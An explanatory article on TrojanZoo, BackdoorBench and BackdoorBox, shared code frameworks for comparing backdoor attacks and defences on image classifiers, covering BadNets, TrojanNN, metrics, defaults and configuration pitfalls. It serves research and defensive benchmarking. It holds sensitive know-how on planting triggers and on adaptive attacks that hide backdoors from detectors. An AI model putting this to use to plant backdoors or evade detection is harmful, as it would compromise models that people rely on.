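# TrojanZoo and other shared frameworks for comparing backdoor attacks and defences

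## Backdoors, detectors and the reasons for shared code

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. The model works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the model gives an answer that the attacker chose in advance. Most research on backdoors concerns neural networks that classify images. The trigger may then be a few pixels in a corner of the image, and the chosen answer is a class label, called the target class. Since 2017, researchers have published many ways of planting backdoors and many defences that detect, remove or weaken them.

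Shared frameworks collect these methods in one code base, so users can run different attacks and defences on the same data under the same settings. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) presented TrojanZoo, an early example, as the first open-source platform built specifically for evaluating backdoor attacks and defences.

### A yellow square on a stop sign

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave what became the standard illustration of a backdoor attack in *BadNets*. Their network sorted US traffic signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They copied some of the training images of stop signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto each sign, labelled the copies as speed limits, and trained the network on the enlarged set. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limits. On signs without the square, its average accuracy was 89.3%, against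 90.0% for a network trained without the altered images. They then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Training on the altered images teaches the same weights both to classify the sign and to detect the square. A second network could detect the square instead, with a final layer that lets its output override the first network's, but an attacker usually cannot add these parts because the user fixes the architecture. In the traffic-sign network, Gu and his co-authors found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present.

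Ordinary testing does not reveal a backdoor. In a simpler experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues trained a network to read each triggered digit as the next one up. It did so more than 99% of the time, while its average error on clean digits was 0.48%, slightly lower than the 0.50% of a network without the backdoor. *Neural Cleanse*, which introduced a detector of the same name, gives the example of face recognition, where a user can confirm that a model identifies a set of test faces correctly but has no guarantee about untested ones. Averages can also hide larger losses on particular classes. The yellow-square backdoor lowered the traffic-sign network's overall accuracy by only 0.7 points, but its accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%.

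### Two routes into a model

A backdoor can arrive in poisoned training data. In this case the defender trains the model, perhaps on images from sources that an attacker can write to. The defender has the examples, their labels, the training program and the finished network, but does not know which examples the attacker altered. In an attack like BadNets, someone inspecting the data carefully might notice stop signs labelled as speed limits. A clean-label attack alters the inputs but leaves their labels correct, so there are no wrong labels to notice. Some defences search the training set for altered examples. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) groups training examples by the activity they cause inside the network, and needs no trusted data.

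The other route is a model trained by a third party. Gu and colleagues distinguish two versions of it. In the first, a user outsources training by sending away the data and a description of the network, then accepts the returned weights if accuracy on a private test set reaches a target. The supplier may have changed anything during training. In the second, a user downloads a finished model. This user typically has the weights and some clean test images, and never sees the poisoned examples.

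A backdoored model may have been made without poisoning the original training data. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) attacked published models without access to their training data. The attack, usually known as TrojanNN, computes a trigger that strongly activates chosen neurons, reconstructs substitute training images from the model, and retrains some of the model's layers.

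Retraining a downloaded model for a new task does not reliably remove a backdoor either. When Gu and his co-authors retrained their backdoored American sign network on Swedish signs, it scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A network without the backdoor, also retrained on Swedish signs, scored 72.7% and 70.2%.

What a defence may use depends on the attack route it assumes. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that nearly 60% proposed methods that work only after training, while about a third intervened during training. Researchers commonly let the defender keep a small set of clean examples even when the defence works only after training, though a customer who can access a model only through an online service may only be able to send inputs and read outputs.

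### Scoring attacks and detectors

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. If 1,000 test images carry the trigger and the model assigns 950 of them to the target class, the ASR is 95%. Including images that truly belong to the target class can inflate the ASR. With ten equally common classes, an attack that had no effect on a perfectly accurate model would still score 10%, because the model would correctly assign a tenth of the images to the target class.

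Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without a trigger that a model labels correctly. Suppose a model without a backdoor correctly labels 9,500 of 10,000 trigger-free images, and a backdoored model correctly labels 9,430. Their clean accuracies are 95.0% and 94.3%, a drop of 0.7 points. Pang and colleagues report this "clean accuracy drop" for attacks, but they use the same name for the accuracy a model loses when someone applies a defence to it, so a reader has to check which two models a figure compares.

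Detectors, which are defences that give a verdict, are evaluated with a different pair of numbers. The true positive rate is the share of compromised cases a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean cases it flags. A detector that flags 90 of 100 triggered images and 5 of 100 clean ones has rates of 0.90 and 0.05. Some detectors judge whole models instead. One that flags 16 of 20 backdoored models and 1 of 20 clean ones has rates of 0.80 and 0.05, but its false positive rate is based on a single flagged model.

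Neither rate means much alone, since a detector that flagged everything would have a perfect true positive rate. Even a false positive rate of 0.05 can produce many false alarms when few inputs carry a trigger. If 10 inputs in 10,000 do, the image detector just described would catch about 9 of them and raise about 500 false alarms.

### Four kinds of defence

Pang and colleagues sort defences by strategy, and the groups differ in what they take in and what they return:

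- Input reformation takes an input and returns an altered copy, for instance one shrunk and enlarged again, in which the trigger may no longer work.
- Input filtering takes an input and returns a verdict on whether it contains a trigger.
- Model sanitisation takes a model and returns a modified one, without deciding whether the original had a backdoor.
- Model inspection takes a model and returns a verdict on it, often with a guess at the target class and the trigger.

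Only filtering and inspection produce detection results, so only they have true and false positive rates. The natural way to test the other two is to measure ASR and clean accuracy before and after applying them. A single ranking of all defences would therefore have to combine measurements of different things.

Methods that clean a training set fall outside this scheme, because Pang and colleagues assume a user who outsourced the training or downloaded the model. This makes Activation Clustering hard to classify. Its inventors used it to find poisoned training examples, but the TrojanZoo paper treats it as an input filter for a finished model, and TrojanZoo's documentation describes it on a page titled *training filtering*. Two tests of Activation Clustering may therefore have used it for quite different tasks.

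### Why published results did not compare

By 2020 the literature held many high scores and few that a reader could set side by side. Pang and colleagues' own example is TrojanNN and Latent Backdoor, an attack that *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) introduced. Latent Backdoor plants a trigger in the early layers of a "teacher" model, so that the backdoor becomes active once a victim adapts the teacher into a "student" model whose labels include the target class. The two papers differed in nearly every setting:

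| Setting | TrojanNN | Latent Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Face, speech and age recognition, sentence attitude, simulated driving | Handwritten digits, traffic signs, faces, irises |
| Trigger shape on faces | Square, Apple logo or watermark | Square |
| Trigger size on faces | 4% to 10% of the image | 4% of the image |
| Trigger transparency on faces | 0% to 70% | Opaque |
| Attacker's data | None of the original training data | Up to 50 images of the target class, plus images of other classes |
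| Model that the ASR describes | The altered model | The student model |

Both papers report results for face recognition with a trigger covering 4% of the image. TrojanNN's ASR was 71.5% on images from the original dataset, and Latent Backdoor's was 100%. These figures can't be used to rank the attacks, because the models and the attackers' data differed. Latent Backdoor was tested on a student model that tells 65 people apart, and its attacker had photographs of the target person. TrojanNN was tested on the original face-recognition network, and its attacker had none of the training photographs.

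Such settings can change a score substantially. Liu and colleagues varied only the transparency of TrojanNN's trigger, and the ASR on original face images fell from 98.8% with an opaque trigger to 59.2% at 50% transparency and 36.2% at 70%. At 70% transparency, the ASR on face images from a different dataset was still 91.0%, so a paper could have reported either 36.2% or 91.0% as the attack's success rate.

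Pang and colleagues also complained that most studies tried a new method against only a few others. Nobody knew, for example, whether the input filter STRIP worked against a newer attack that trains a model to make triggered and clean inputs look alike internally. They further objected that many evaluations of defences assumed a fixed attacker rather than an adaptive one, who would respond to the defence. Latent Backdoor already includes an adaptive step. After planting the trigger, the attacker restores the teacher's original output layer, which has no label for the target class, so a detector that checks the teacher's labels one by one finds nothing. Testing against only a fixed attacker has become less common but persists. In the survey by Abad and colleagues, about 58% of defence papers considered an adaptive attacker.

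Some shared code already existed in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a general library for machine-learning security. IBM later donated it to the Linux Foundation, according to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page. ART at first mostly addressed evasion, in which an attacker alters a model's input without tampering with the model itself. Version 0.3.0 added a method for finding backdoor examples in training data, according to IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0*. The contents of *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) list eighteen evasion attacks and one filter against backdoors, based on Activation Clustering. When Pang and colleagues compared ART with TrojanZoo, they counted three backdoor attacks and three defences in ART. Its documentation now lists more than ten poisoning attacks, though not all of them plant backdoors.

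The other similar project was TrojAI, a contest that supplied over 10,000 backdoored models, including image classifiers and language models. It tested only model inspection. Contestants did not know which attacks had produced the models and could not change those attacks, so the contest could rank detectors but not show which attacks defeated a given detector or how well an adaptive attacker would do.

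### Three things "reproducible" can mean

Shared code serves three aims that people often confuse. The least ambitious is to rerun a paper's original program with the same data and settings and check that it produces the published number. Even this is not always possible. Abad and colleagues found source code for about 80% of the papers they surveyed.

A harder test is to get the same result from new code, which checks whether the method works as described without relying on some accident of the original program. Frameworks contain many such re-implementations, and some follow the original more closely than others. According to ART's documentation, Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.poisoning*, its version of the Bullseye Polytope attack is based on the inventors' code. The documentation calls ART's version of another attack, Feature Collision, a "close implementation" because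 the program calculates the size of a network layer that the paper fixed at 2,048. It therefore recommends larger values for a related parameter, and anyone who used the paper's value for that parameter in ART would run a slightly different attack. Activation Clustering is unusual because *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* released the method through ART, so ART's version descends from the inventors' own. TrojanZoo's documentation links to it as another implementation.

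The third aim is to learn whether a finding holds in new conditions, such as other images, networks or triggers. Even correct code and accurately reported results on one dataset don't guarantee that. Abad and colleagues ran published defences on datasets of increasing difficulty, from the handwritten digits of MNIST to ImageNet-1K, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. On ImageNet-1K, all but one of the defences either left the backdoor working or ruined the model's clean accuracy.

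A framework user often changes the code and the test conditions in the same run. If a detector then scores well below its published figure, the re-implementation may contain an error, its default settings may differ from the original paper's, or the detector may be weaker on the new data. To tell these explanations apart, the user can first run the new code under the paper's conditions, and change the data or the network only after reproducing the published figure.

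## How TrojanZoo is built

TrojanZoo is a Python framework for image classification that runs on PyTorch, a common library for building neural networks. Pang and colleagues describe three components. The attack library starts from clean models and clean images and produces backdoored models and triggered images. The defence library contains methods that operate on those models or images. The analysis engine calculates metrics for attacks and defences and includes tools for examining why a defence succeeded or failed. One tool traces which neurons respond to an input, and another compares attribution maps, which show the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction.

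TrojanZoo's code has two packages, according to the README file in its repository. The `trojanzoo` package contains utilities and abstract classes, which define what every dataset, model, attack or defence must provide. The `trojanvision` package implements these classes for images. In 2022 Pang and colleagues planned to add other settings, including language processing and federated learning, in which many devices jointly train one model, but the repository still covers only images.

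Users can extract ordinary PyTorch objects from TrojanZoo's datasets and models, so they can create a backdoored model in TrojanZoo and test it with a detector from somewhere else.

### A run in three commands

The README gives one command for each stage of a simple test. The example dataset is CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. The network is ResNet18, a convolutional network with 18 layers.

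The run begins with a command that trains a clean ResNet18 to about 95% accuracy. By default, TrojanZoo keeps datasets in `./data/data` and models in `./data/model`. The rest of the run needs the trained weights, which TrojanZoo saves only if the command includes `--save`.

The next command loads those weights and carries out the BadNets attack by retraining the clean model for 50 epochs (passes through the training data). According to TrojanZoo's documentation page *attacks*, the default target class is class 0 and the default poisoning rate is 1%. For each batch of clean images, the program picks some at random, adds the trigger to copies of them, labels the copies as the target class and appends them to the batch. The default trigger is a white square of 3 by 3 pixels, but the README's command includes `--mark_random_init`, which starts from random pixel values instead. With `--save`,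 TrojanZoo saves the result in a folder whose path contains the names of the dataset, network and attack, and builds the file name from the attack's settings.

The last command runs Neural Cleanse on the backdoored model. It repeats the dataset, network, attack and attack settings, which TrojanZoo needs to rebuild the attack and find the stored files. For each of the ten classes, Neural Cleanse searches for a small trigger that would make the model assign any image to that class. If one class needs a much smaller trigger than the others, the detector treats the model as backdoored. Neural Cleanse took about 30 minutes per model in tests by Pang and colleagues. The README's example omits `--save` for this command, so running it as written shows the scores on screen but doesn't save them.

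These commands produce one backdoored model and one verdict, whereas Pang and colleagues averaged results over ten backdoored models for each attack under each setting. The example also doesn't run Neural Cleanse on the clean ResNet18, so it doesn't measure false positives.

### Where the settings come from

The commands above specify only a few of the settings that affect the result. The rest can come from several places, which the README lists in rising order of priority:

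1. Package defaults, which come with the code.
2. User defaults, in a folder in the user's home directory.
3. Workspace defaults, in a `configs` folder inside the current project.
4. A configuration file that the user names with `--config`.
5. Options on the command line.

A value from a later source replaces one from an earlier source. If none of them sets a parameter, TrojanZoo uses the default in the method's own code. TrojanZoo's configuration class can also store a separate value of a parameter for each dataset, so switching from CIFAR-10 to traffic signs may also change the parameter values.

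This system saves typing, but the same command can run different experiments. If a researcher sets the poisoning rate to 10% in the home directory for one project and forgets about it, every later attack will use 10% unless a higher-priority setting replaces it. A colleague who runs the same command on another computer will get the package's value. Each TrojanZoo module has a `summary()` function that prints its settings, and saving this output with the scores is safer than saving only the command.

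A default can even decide which of two attacks looks stronger. BadNets in TrojanZoo has a parameter called `train_mode`, which controls how triggered images enter training. The default, `batch`, adds them to each batch as described above. The `dataset` mode mixes them into the whole training set once, so their number varies from batch to batch. In `loss` mode, the program calculates the training error separately on clean and triggered images, then adds the two with a small weight on the triggered ones. Pang and colleagues compared the modes with the poisoning rate, or the weight in `loss` mode, at 0.01:

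| Mode | BadNets ASR | TrojanNN ASR | Reflection Backdoor ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| `batch` | 72.4% | 91.5% | 79.2% |
| `dataset` | 59.3% | 72.2% | 46.2% |
| `loss` | 21.6% | 22.9% | 18.1% |

Reflection Backdoor, which uses a reflection of another image as its trigger, scores 6.8 points higher than BadNets in `batch` mode and 13.1 points lower in `dataset` mode. The caption describes the triggers as opaque, but BadNets' 72.4% matches the paper's result for a trigger with 80% transparency. Elsewhere the paper reports 94.5% for an opaque trigger of the same size. The comparison between modes may still hold, but a user reproducing the figures would have to try both levels of transparency.

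Using the default settings does not guarantee equal conditions either. TrojanZoo's base class for clean-label attacks defaults to `dataset` mode, while BadNets defaults to `batch`, so comparing BadNets with a clean-label attack would vary the mixing method as well as the attack.

The defaults in the documentation also differ from those in the 2022 paper. The values on the right come from the documentation pages TrojanZoo's *normal*, which covers attacks, and TrojanZoo's *model_inspection*:

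| Method and setting | 2022 paper | Documentation |
|---|---|---|
| TrojanNN: activation that the trigger should produce | 10 | 100 |
| TrojanNN: steps for optimising the trigger | 20 | 1,000 |
| Latent Backdoor: images sampled per class | 1,000 | 100 |
| TrojanNet: multiplier on the added module's output | 100 | 2 |
| ABS: weight during trigger recovery | 0.1, 10 or 100, depending on trigger size | 500 |

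A package configuration file could override any value in the right-hand column, so the current program may still behave like the one used for the paper, despite the differences in the table. "TrojanZoo with default settings" is therefore an incomplete description of an experiment.

TrojanZoo's documentation sometimes contradicts itself. On the *attack_agnostic* page, the code for Fine-Pruning, a defence that removes rarely used neurons and then retrains the model, has a default pruning ratio of 0.95, but the explanation below it gives the default as 0.02. The paper's value is 0.95.

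Transparency is another trap. The paper blends a trigger into an image x with this formula:

x ⊕ r = (1 − m) ⊙ [(1 − α)x + αp] + m ⊙ x

Here p is the trigger's pattern, ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and the mask m is 1 where the image stays unchanged and 0 where the trigger goes. In this formula, the trigger is opaque at α = 1 and invisible at α = 0. The paper's experiments use the reverse convention, in which α = 0 means opaque, and most attacks weaken sharply above 0.6. The code's default, `mark_alpha=1.0`, would make the trigger invisible under the experiments' convention, so the code evidently follows the formula. Anyone who copies α = 0.8 from the paper's results into `mark_alpha` will probably test a trigger that is 80% opaque instead of 20%.

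### What the framework contains

Published counts of TrojanZoo's contents depend on the date. A version of the paper from 22 December 2020, in which Pang and colleagues used the subtitle *Everything you ever wanted to know about neural backdoors (but were afraid to ask)*, lists 12 attacks and 15 defences. The version of 6 February 2022 lists 8 attacks and 14 defences. Both count six attack metrics and ten defence metrics. The 2022 inventory is as follows:

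| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Attacks | BadNets, Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor, TrojanNN, Reflection Backdoor, Targeted Backdoor, Latent Backdoor, Adversarial Backdoor Embedding, Input-Model Co-optimization (IMC) |
| Input reformation | Randomized Smoothing, Down-Upsampling, Manifold Projection |
| Input filtering | Activation Clustering, Spectral Signature, STRIP, NEO |
| Model sanitisation | Adversarial Retraining, Fine-Pruning |
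| Model inspection | Neural Cleanse, DeepInspect, TABOR, NeuronInspect, ABS |
| Attack metrics | ASR, trojan misclassification confidence, clean accuracy drop, clean classification confidence, area under the ASR and accuracy-drop curve, neuron-separation ratio |
| Defence metrics | Fall in ASR, misclassification confidence, clean accuracy drop, clean classification confidence, true positive rate, false positive rate, anomaly index, size of the recovered trigger, its overlap with the real trigger, running time |

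The later list omits four attacks (Dynamic Backdoor, Clean-Label Backdoor, Hidden Trigger Backdoor and Blind Backdoor) and one defence, the input filter Februus. Three of these attacks belonged to a category for attackers who can influence training only through poisoned data or altered training code, and the 2022 paper dropped that category. The documentation still includes a base class for clean-label attacks, so neither paper's count is a reliable guide to the current code.

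The paper's Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor appears in the code as TrojanNet, which is a different attack from TrojanNN. TrojanZoo's Latent Backdoor keeps only the original attack's trigger-optimisation method and retraining objective, and omits the teacher-to-student transfer that was its main purpose. Pang and colleagues report results for 12 of the library's 14 defences, leaving out Activation Clustering and Spectral Signature.

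According to both versions of the paper, TrojanZoo includes six datasets, five networks and five downstream classifiers, the final parts that a user adds to a downloaded model. The 2022 experiments mainly use five datasets and three networks (ResNet18, DenseNet121 and VGG13). CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have 10 and 100 classes of small photographs, and GTSRB has 43 classes of German traffic signs. The other two are small subsets of larger datasets with the same names. The paper's "ImageNet" has 10 classes, compared with 1,000 in the version that Abad and colleagues used, and its "VGGFace2" has 20 classes of face photographs.

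The number of classes affects what an ASR means. On the ten-class ImageNet, six of the attacks had an ASR between 11.2% and 12.0% with 80% transparent triggers of 7 by 7 pixels, close to the 10% expected from guessing. With 1,000 classes, guessing would give 0.1%, so the same ASR would indicate a real effect. The number of classes also affects detection, because Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger for every class and would need a hundred times as many searches on the full-sized ImageNet.

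Users can make subsets with a function described on TrojanZoo's *datasets* page. The function takes either a list of classes or a number of classes to choose at random. The default name of a random subset includes the number of classes but not which ones they are, so two laboratories could have subsets with the same name but different images unless they share the class list.

### Three less familiar attack metrics

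Trojan misclassification confidence is the average confidence that a model assigns to the target class when an attack succeeds. It can distinguish two attacks with the same ASR, but it excludes failed attempts. On CIFAR-10 with a mostly transparent trigger, Reflection Backdoor had an ASR of 52.1% and a confidence of 1.0. On the ten-class ImageNet with an opaque trigger, Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor had an ASR of 100% and a confidence of 0.50. Ranking these results by confidence alone would put Reflection Backdoor first, even though it failed almost half the time.

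The area under the ASR and accuracy-drop curve measures how much clean accuracy an attacker gives up for a higher ASR. Pang and colleagues vary the share of triggered images in the training data, keep the loss of clean accuracy below 3%, and rescale both quantities to run from 0 to 1. If accuracy loss rises in direct proportion to ASR, the area is 0.5. If an attack instead achieves 90% of its possible gain in ASR with 10% of the total accuracy loss, and straight lines join the points, the area is 0.10. A smaller area is better for the attacker, unlike the more common "AUC" of a detector, for which larger values are better. IMC, which optimises the trigger and the model together, had the smallest area. Because rescaling removes the actual levels, an attack whose ASR never exceeds 20% could have the same area as one that reaches 100%.

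The neuron-separation ratio measures how much the neurons activated by clean inputs differ from those activated by triggered inputs. In the model's second-to-last layer, the program finds the k most active neurons for clean inputs and the k most active for triggered ones. It then calculates the fraction of all neurons in either set that appear in both, and subtracts that fraction from 1. If each set has ten neurons and they share five, the ratio is 1 − 5/15, or 0.67. A value of 0 means the sets are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap.

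Pang and colleagues measured a separation ratio of 0.03 on a clean model and between 0.54 and 0.65 on models with six different backdoors. Fine-Pruning reduced the backdoored models' ratios to between 0.18 and 0.38. The meaning of these figures depends on the choice of k. TrojanZoo's corresponding function has a default ratio setting of 0.5, which suggests that it selects half the neurons in the layer. Two random halves would have a separation ratio of about 0.67, so values near 0.6 could mean that clean and triggered inputs activate almost unrelated sets of neurons. The function returns the overlap, which a user must subtract from 1 to get the paper's ratio.

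### Adding a detector

A new detector is written as a subclass, which inherits the general behaviour of an existing class and adds its own method. The README requires every new defence to inherit from the `Defense` base class and gives Neural Cleanse as an example. Defences can also inherit from more specific classes. Neural Cleanse, TABOR and ABS inherit from `ModelInspection`, and NEO inherits from `InputFiltering`, according to TrojanZoo's *input_filtering* page.

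A detector's parent class should match the kind of output the detector gives. STRIP, for example, returns a list of yes-or-no answers with twice as many entries as there are test inputs, presumably because it checks a clean and a triggered copy of each. A detector that classifies whole models would not return such a list.

The user then registers the class by adding its name to a dictionary in `trojanvision`. The README's example does this for an attack with `trojanvision.attacks.class_dict[attack_name]=AttackClass`, and defences have a separate dictionary. The user can then put the detector's defaults in a YAML or JSON configuration file with the same name, without changing TrojanZoo's code. The main benefit is that the new detector can run against the existing attacks without a separate test program for each one.

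TrojanZoo does not check at registration whether a detector uses only information that a real defender would have. A defence can access the attack it is facing, including the true trigger. This is useful for scoring, such as measuring how much a recovered trigger overlaps with the real one. But NEO also takes the trigger's size from the attack, on the documented assumption that the defender knows it. Someone adding a detector has to keep such information out of the detection step or state the assumption alongside the results.

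### Maintenance

The TrojanZoo repository dates from May 2020. Its latest release, version 2.0.3, came out on 10 November 2023, according to RepositoryStats' *ain-soph/trojanzoo*, which listed 18 releases. Pang and colleagues' package-index page also gives 2.0.3 as the version to download. This version requires Python 3.11 or later, PyTorch 2.0.0 or later and torchvision 0.15.0 or later, and users must install these themselves. About ten months after the release, the repository had 10 open and 64 closed issues.

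The project's to-do list still includes unit tests, which automatically check small parts of a program. TrojanZoo's *Releases* lists fixes for the kind of errors such tests can catch. One fix changed a learning rate for defences from a whole number to a decimal, as the documented values are 0.1 and 0.01. Another corrected a bug in the weights for the GTSRB traffic-sign dataset.

The last release for Python 3.9 also contained "huge updates and breaking changes", so scripts written at the time of the first paper may not work with the current version. The README recommends installing a copy of the repository that users can update with `git pull`. An update during a project can change the code without changing the version number, so a reproducible comparison should record the Git commit hash, which identifies the exact state of the code.

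## Choosing among TrojanZoo, BackdoorBench and BackdoorBox

Two later libraries, BackdoorBench and BackdoorBox, do much the same job as TrojanZoo. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark with a public table of results as well as code. *BackdoorBox* (Li, Ya and colleagues, 2023) introduced a toolbox that works with a researcher's own data, models and programs. All three run on PyTorch and test image classifiers, but they contain different defences and need different inputs.

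### Contents in the papers and in the repositories

BackdoorBench began with 8 attacks and 9 defences. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) counted 20 attacks and 32 defences in a longer version of the paper, as did Wu and colleagues in the version published by the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in August 2025. The repository has fewer, with 16 attacks and 28 defences listed in its README in November 2025. The missing attacks are Adap-Blend, TaCT, BELT and Marksman, and the missing defences are AEVA, FREAK and SCALE-UP. The paper also counts STRIP twice, once as a filter for training data and once as a filter for inputs to a finished model. The guide on BackdoorBench's website still lists the original 8 attacks and 9 defences.

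The BackdoorBox paper and repository also differ. Li and colleagues listed 13 attacks and 10 defences in the 2023 paper. By November 2025 the repository's README listed 14 attacks and 11 defences, but three defences from the paper (DBD, Spectral Signatures and CutMix) had moved to a list of methods "under development". Anyone planning an experiment from one of these papers should first check that the repository contains the methods they need.

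The libraries differ most in how many repair (model sanitisation) methods they include. By the categories in the 2024 paper, BackdoorBench's README lists about 15, BackdoorBox has four and TrojanZoo has two. Fine-Pruning is the only defence in all three libraries, though BackdoorBox splits it into separate pruning and fine-tuning methods. TrojanZoo and BackdoorBench also share Neural Cleanse, STRIP, Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, so a user can compare two re-implementations of each.

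Attack names don't reliably show which attacks the frameworks share. BackdoorBench's SSBA and BackdoorBox's ISSBA come from the same paper, as do Input-aware and IAD. Both frameworks implement Reflection Backdoor under the name Refool, but BackdoorBox's README describes its version as simplified.

The frameworks can also use different settings for attacks with the same name. BackdoorBox's BadNets example poisons 5% of the training images and uses class 1 as the target class, while TrojanZoo's defaults are 1% and class 0.

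### Counting model inspectors

Model inspection is TrojanZoo's main advantage. Its documentation still describes all five inspectors from the 2022 paper. BackdoorBench's 2024 paper marks two defences, Neural Cleanse and AEVA, as able to decide whether a model has a backdoor. AEVA, which examines a model only through its outputs, is missing from BackdoorBench's README, so only Neural Cleanse remains. BackdoorBox has no inspectors, although its README lists both defences as under development.

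BackdoorBench's one inspector, Neural Cleanse, serves mostly as a repair method. It can use the trigger it recovers to repair the model, and BackdoorBench classifies it as both a repair method and a detector. In the 2022 evaluations, Wu and colleagues measured each resulting model's clean accuracy, its ASR and how often it classified triggered images correctly. These figures measure how well Neural Cleanse repaired a model, but not whether it correctly identified the model as backdoored or clean. Every test also involved an attack, so there were no clean models on which to measure false alarms.

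### Methods that BackdoorBench leaves out

BackdoorBench deliberately excludes some methods. Wu and colleagues accept a method if it is easy to implement and reproduce and is either a classic or recently published by a leading conference or journal. They found that some published methods have many parameters to set and several steps, some of which depend on another algorithm or a rule of thumb. The 2024 paper adds that the results of such methods may vary randomly even when the settings stay the same.

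This rule makes sense because a programmer who re-implements a complicated method from an incomplete description has to guess the missing details, and a poor score may then reflect the guesses rather than the method. But the rule also narrows what a ranking covers. Suppose researchers have published ten repair methods and BackdoorBench excludes four because they are hard to reproduce. The top-ranked method is then the best of six, and the ranking doesn't show how it compares with the other four.

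Because the rule excludes methods selectively, it can also bias the results. If complicated attacks tend to be harder to stop, leaving them out makes every defence look better. Leaving out unstable defences probably raises average defence performance too, so the average describes defences that other people can get to work, not published defences in general. The rule may also help explain the shortage of model inspectors, since many run a separate optimisation for each class. This is a guess, because Wu and colleagues' statement of the rule doesn't name the excluded methods.

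A second gap is that BackdoorBench's 2024 results omit most of the possible test combinations. The 2022 evaluation covered all 8,000 combinations of 8 attacks, 9 defences plus a run with no defence, 5 poisoning rates, 4 datasets and 5 networks. The 2024 paper reports 11,492 combinations, about 22% of the 51,200 possible with 20 attacks, 32 defences, 5 poisoning rates, 4 datasets and 4 networks. An average over all available results might therefore cover different conditions for different defences, so a fair comparison should use only the conditions that the defences share.

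### Code structure and inputs

BackdoorBench's code is flatter than TrojanZoo's. In 2022 Wu and colleagues contrasted their style, in which each module is a function, with TrojanZoo's use of classes. They later organised the algorithms into classes too, but still avoided long chains of inheritance. Most of an attack's or defence's steps are in one script, such as `attack/badnet.py` or `defense/abl.py`, which makes a single method easier to read. In TrojanZoo, someone reading Neural Cleanse also has to read the `ModelInspection` class it inherits from. But BackdoorBench's flat structure may require a programmer to make the same correction in many scripts.

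BackdoorBox has one interface for each family of methods. All attacks that only poison data share a base class, which checks the dataset, creates poisoned training and test sets, trains the model and calculates the scores. The user gets the data with `get_poisoned_dataset` and the model with `get_model`. Repair methods share a sequence of repairing the model, retrieving it and testing it, so a researcher can replace one with another without rewriting the rest of the experiment.

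The interface is less uniform for attacks that control training, so a script can't treat all attacks alike. IAD, for example, may keep changing its poisoned images during training, so the user has to call `get_poisoned_dataset` after training instead of before it.

The libraries also differ in what a defence needs before it can run. TrojanZoo's defence command rebuilds the attack from its settings and loads the stored model. BackdoorBench's defence scripts take the name of the folder where an attack script saved the model and the poisoned data. BackdoorBox's example for the ShrinkPad defence, which shrinks each image and then pads it, takes the path to a file of model weights. This arrangement is the easiest of the three to use with a model from elsewhere, provided the user also supplies the network's code.

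BackdoorBox is also the most convenient for new datasets. It accepts any collection of images that PyTorch's `DatasetFolder` class can load, which usually means one folder per class. TrojanZoo users have to write and register a dataset class. BackdoorBench's README lists only four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class collection of small photographs.

BackdoorBox also has a `deterministic` setting, which should make two runs on the same computer and software produce the same model. They would normally produce different models, even with the same settings, because training involves random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the images. Different hardware or another version of PyTorch may still change the result, and repeating a run exactly doesn't show whether its result is typical.

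### Where the trigger enters the image

Before an image reaches a network, a training program may crop it at random, flip it and rescale its pixel values. BackdoorBox lets users choose where in this sequence to add the trigger, with separate settings for training and testing. According to Li and colleagues, most existing methods can add the trigger only at the end.

The point at which the trigger is added can change the attack substantially. BackdoorBox's BadNets example puts a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the bottom right corner of CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 by 32 pixels. A common training augmentation adds a border of 4 pixels on every side and then crops the image back to its original size at a random position. The crop has 9 possible vertical positions and 9 horizontal ones, or 81 in all. If the trigger is added before the crop, 25 of these positions keep the whole square, 24 keep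 part of it and 32 keep none of it.

At a poisoning rate of 5%, 2,500 of the 50,000 training images are poisoned and carry the target label. If the program adds the trigger before cropping, about 990 of them would have no visible trigger in an average pass through the data. Adding it after cropping keeps the complete square in the same place in all 2,500.

The two versions also represent different attackers. Someone who uploads poisoned photographs to a public website can alter them only before the victim's program processes them. Adding a trigger after cropping requires access to the training program. An experiment that adds the trigger last may therefore exaggerate what an attacker who only uploads photographs can do.

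The order can affect defences as well. ShrinkPad works against a corner trigger by changing its size and position. A network that saw the trigger in several positions during training is more likely to respond after ShrinkPad moves it than a network that saw it in only one. The same defence could therefore look strong or weak depending on a detail of the attack's code.

At test time, it also matters whether the trigger goes through the same processing as a real image. If a program shrinks a photograph from 1,000 pixels wide to 224, a trigger 3 pixels wide becomes less than 1 pixel wide. Pasting a 3-pixel trigger onto the image after it has shrunk would make the test much easier for the attacker.

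### Models and data to download

Of the three, only BackdoorBench has a README that offers backdoored models for download. Each file contains a model and the poisoned training and test data, which `load_attack_result` loads together. BackdoorBench also supplies prepared triggers or images for some attacks that take a long time to generate. Users of TrojanZoo and BackdoorBox create their models with the scripts those libraries provide.

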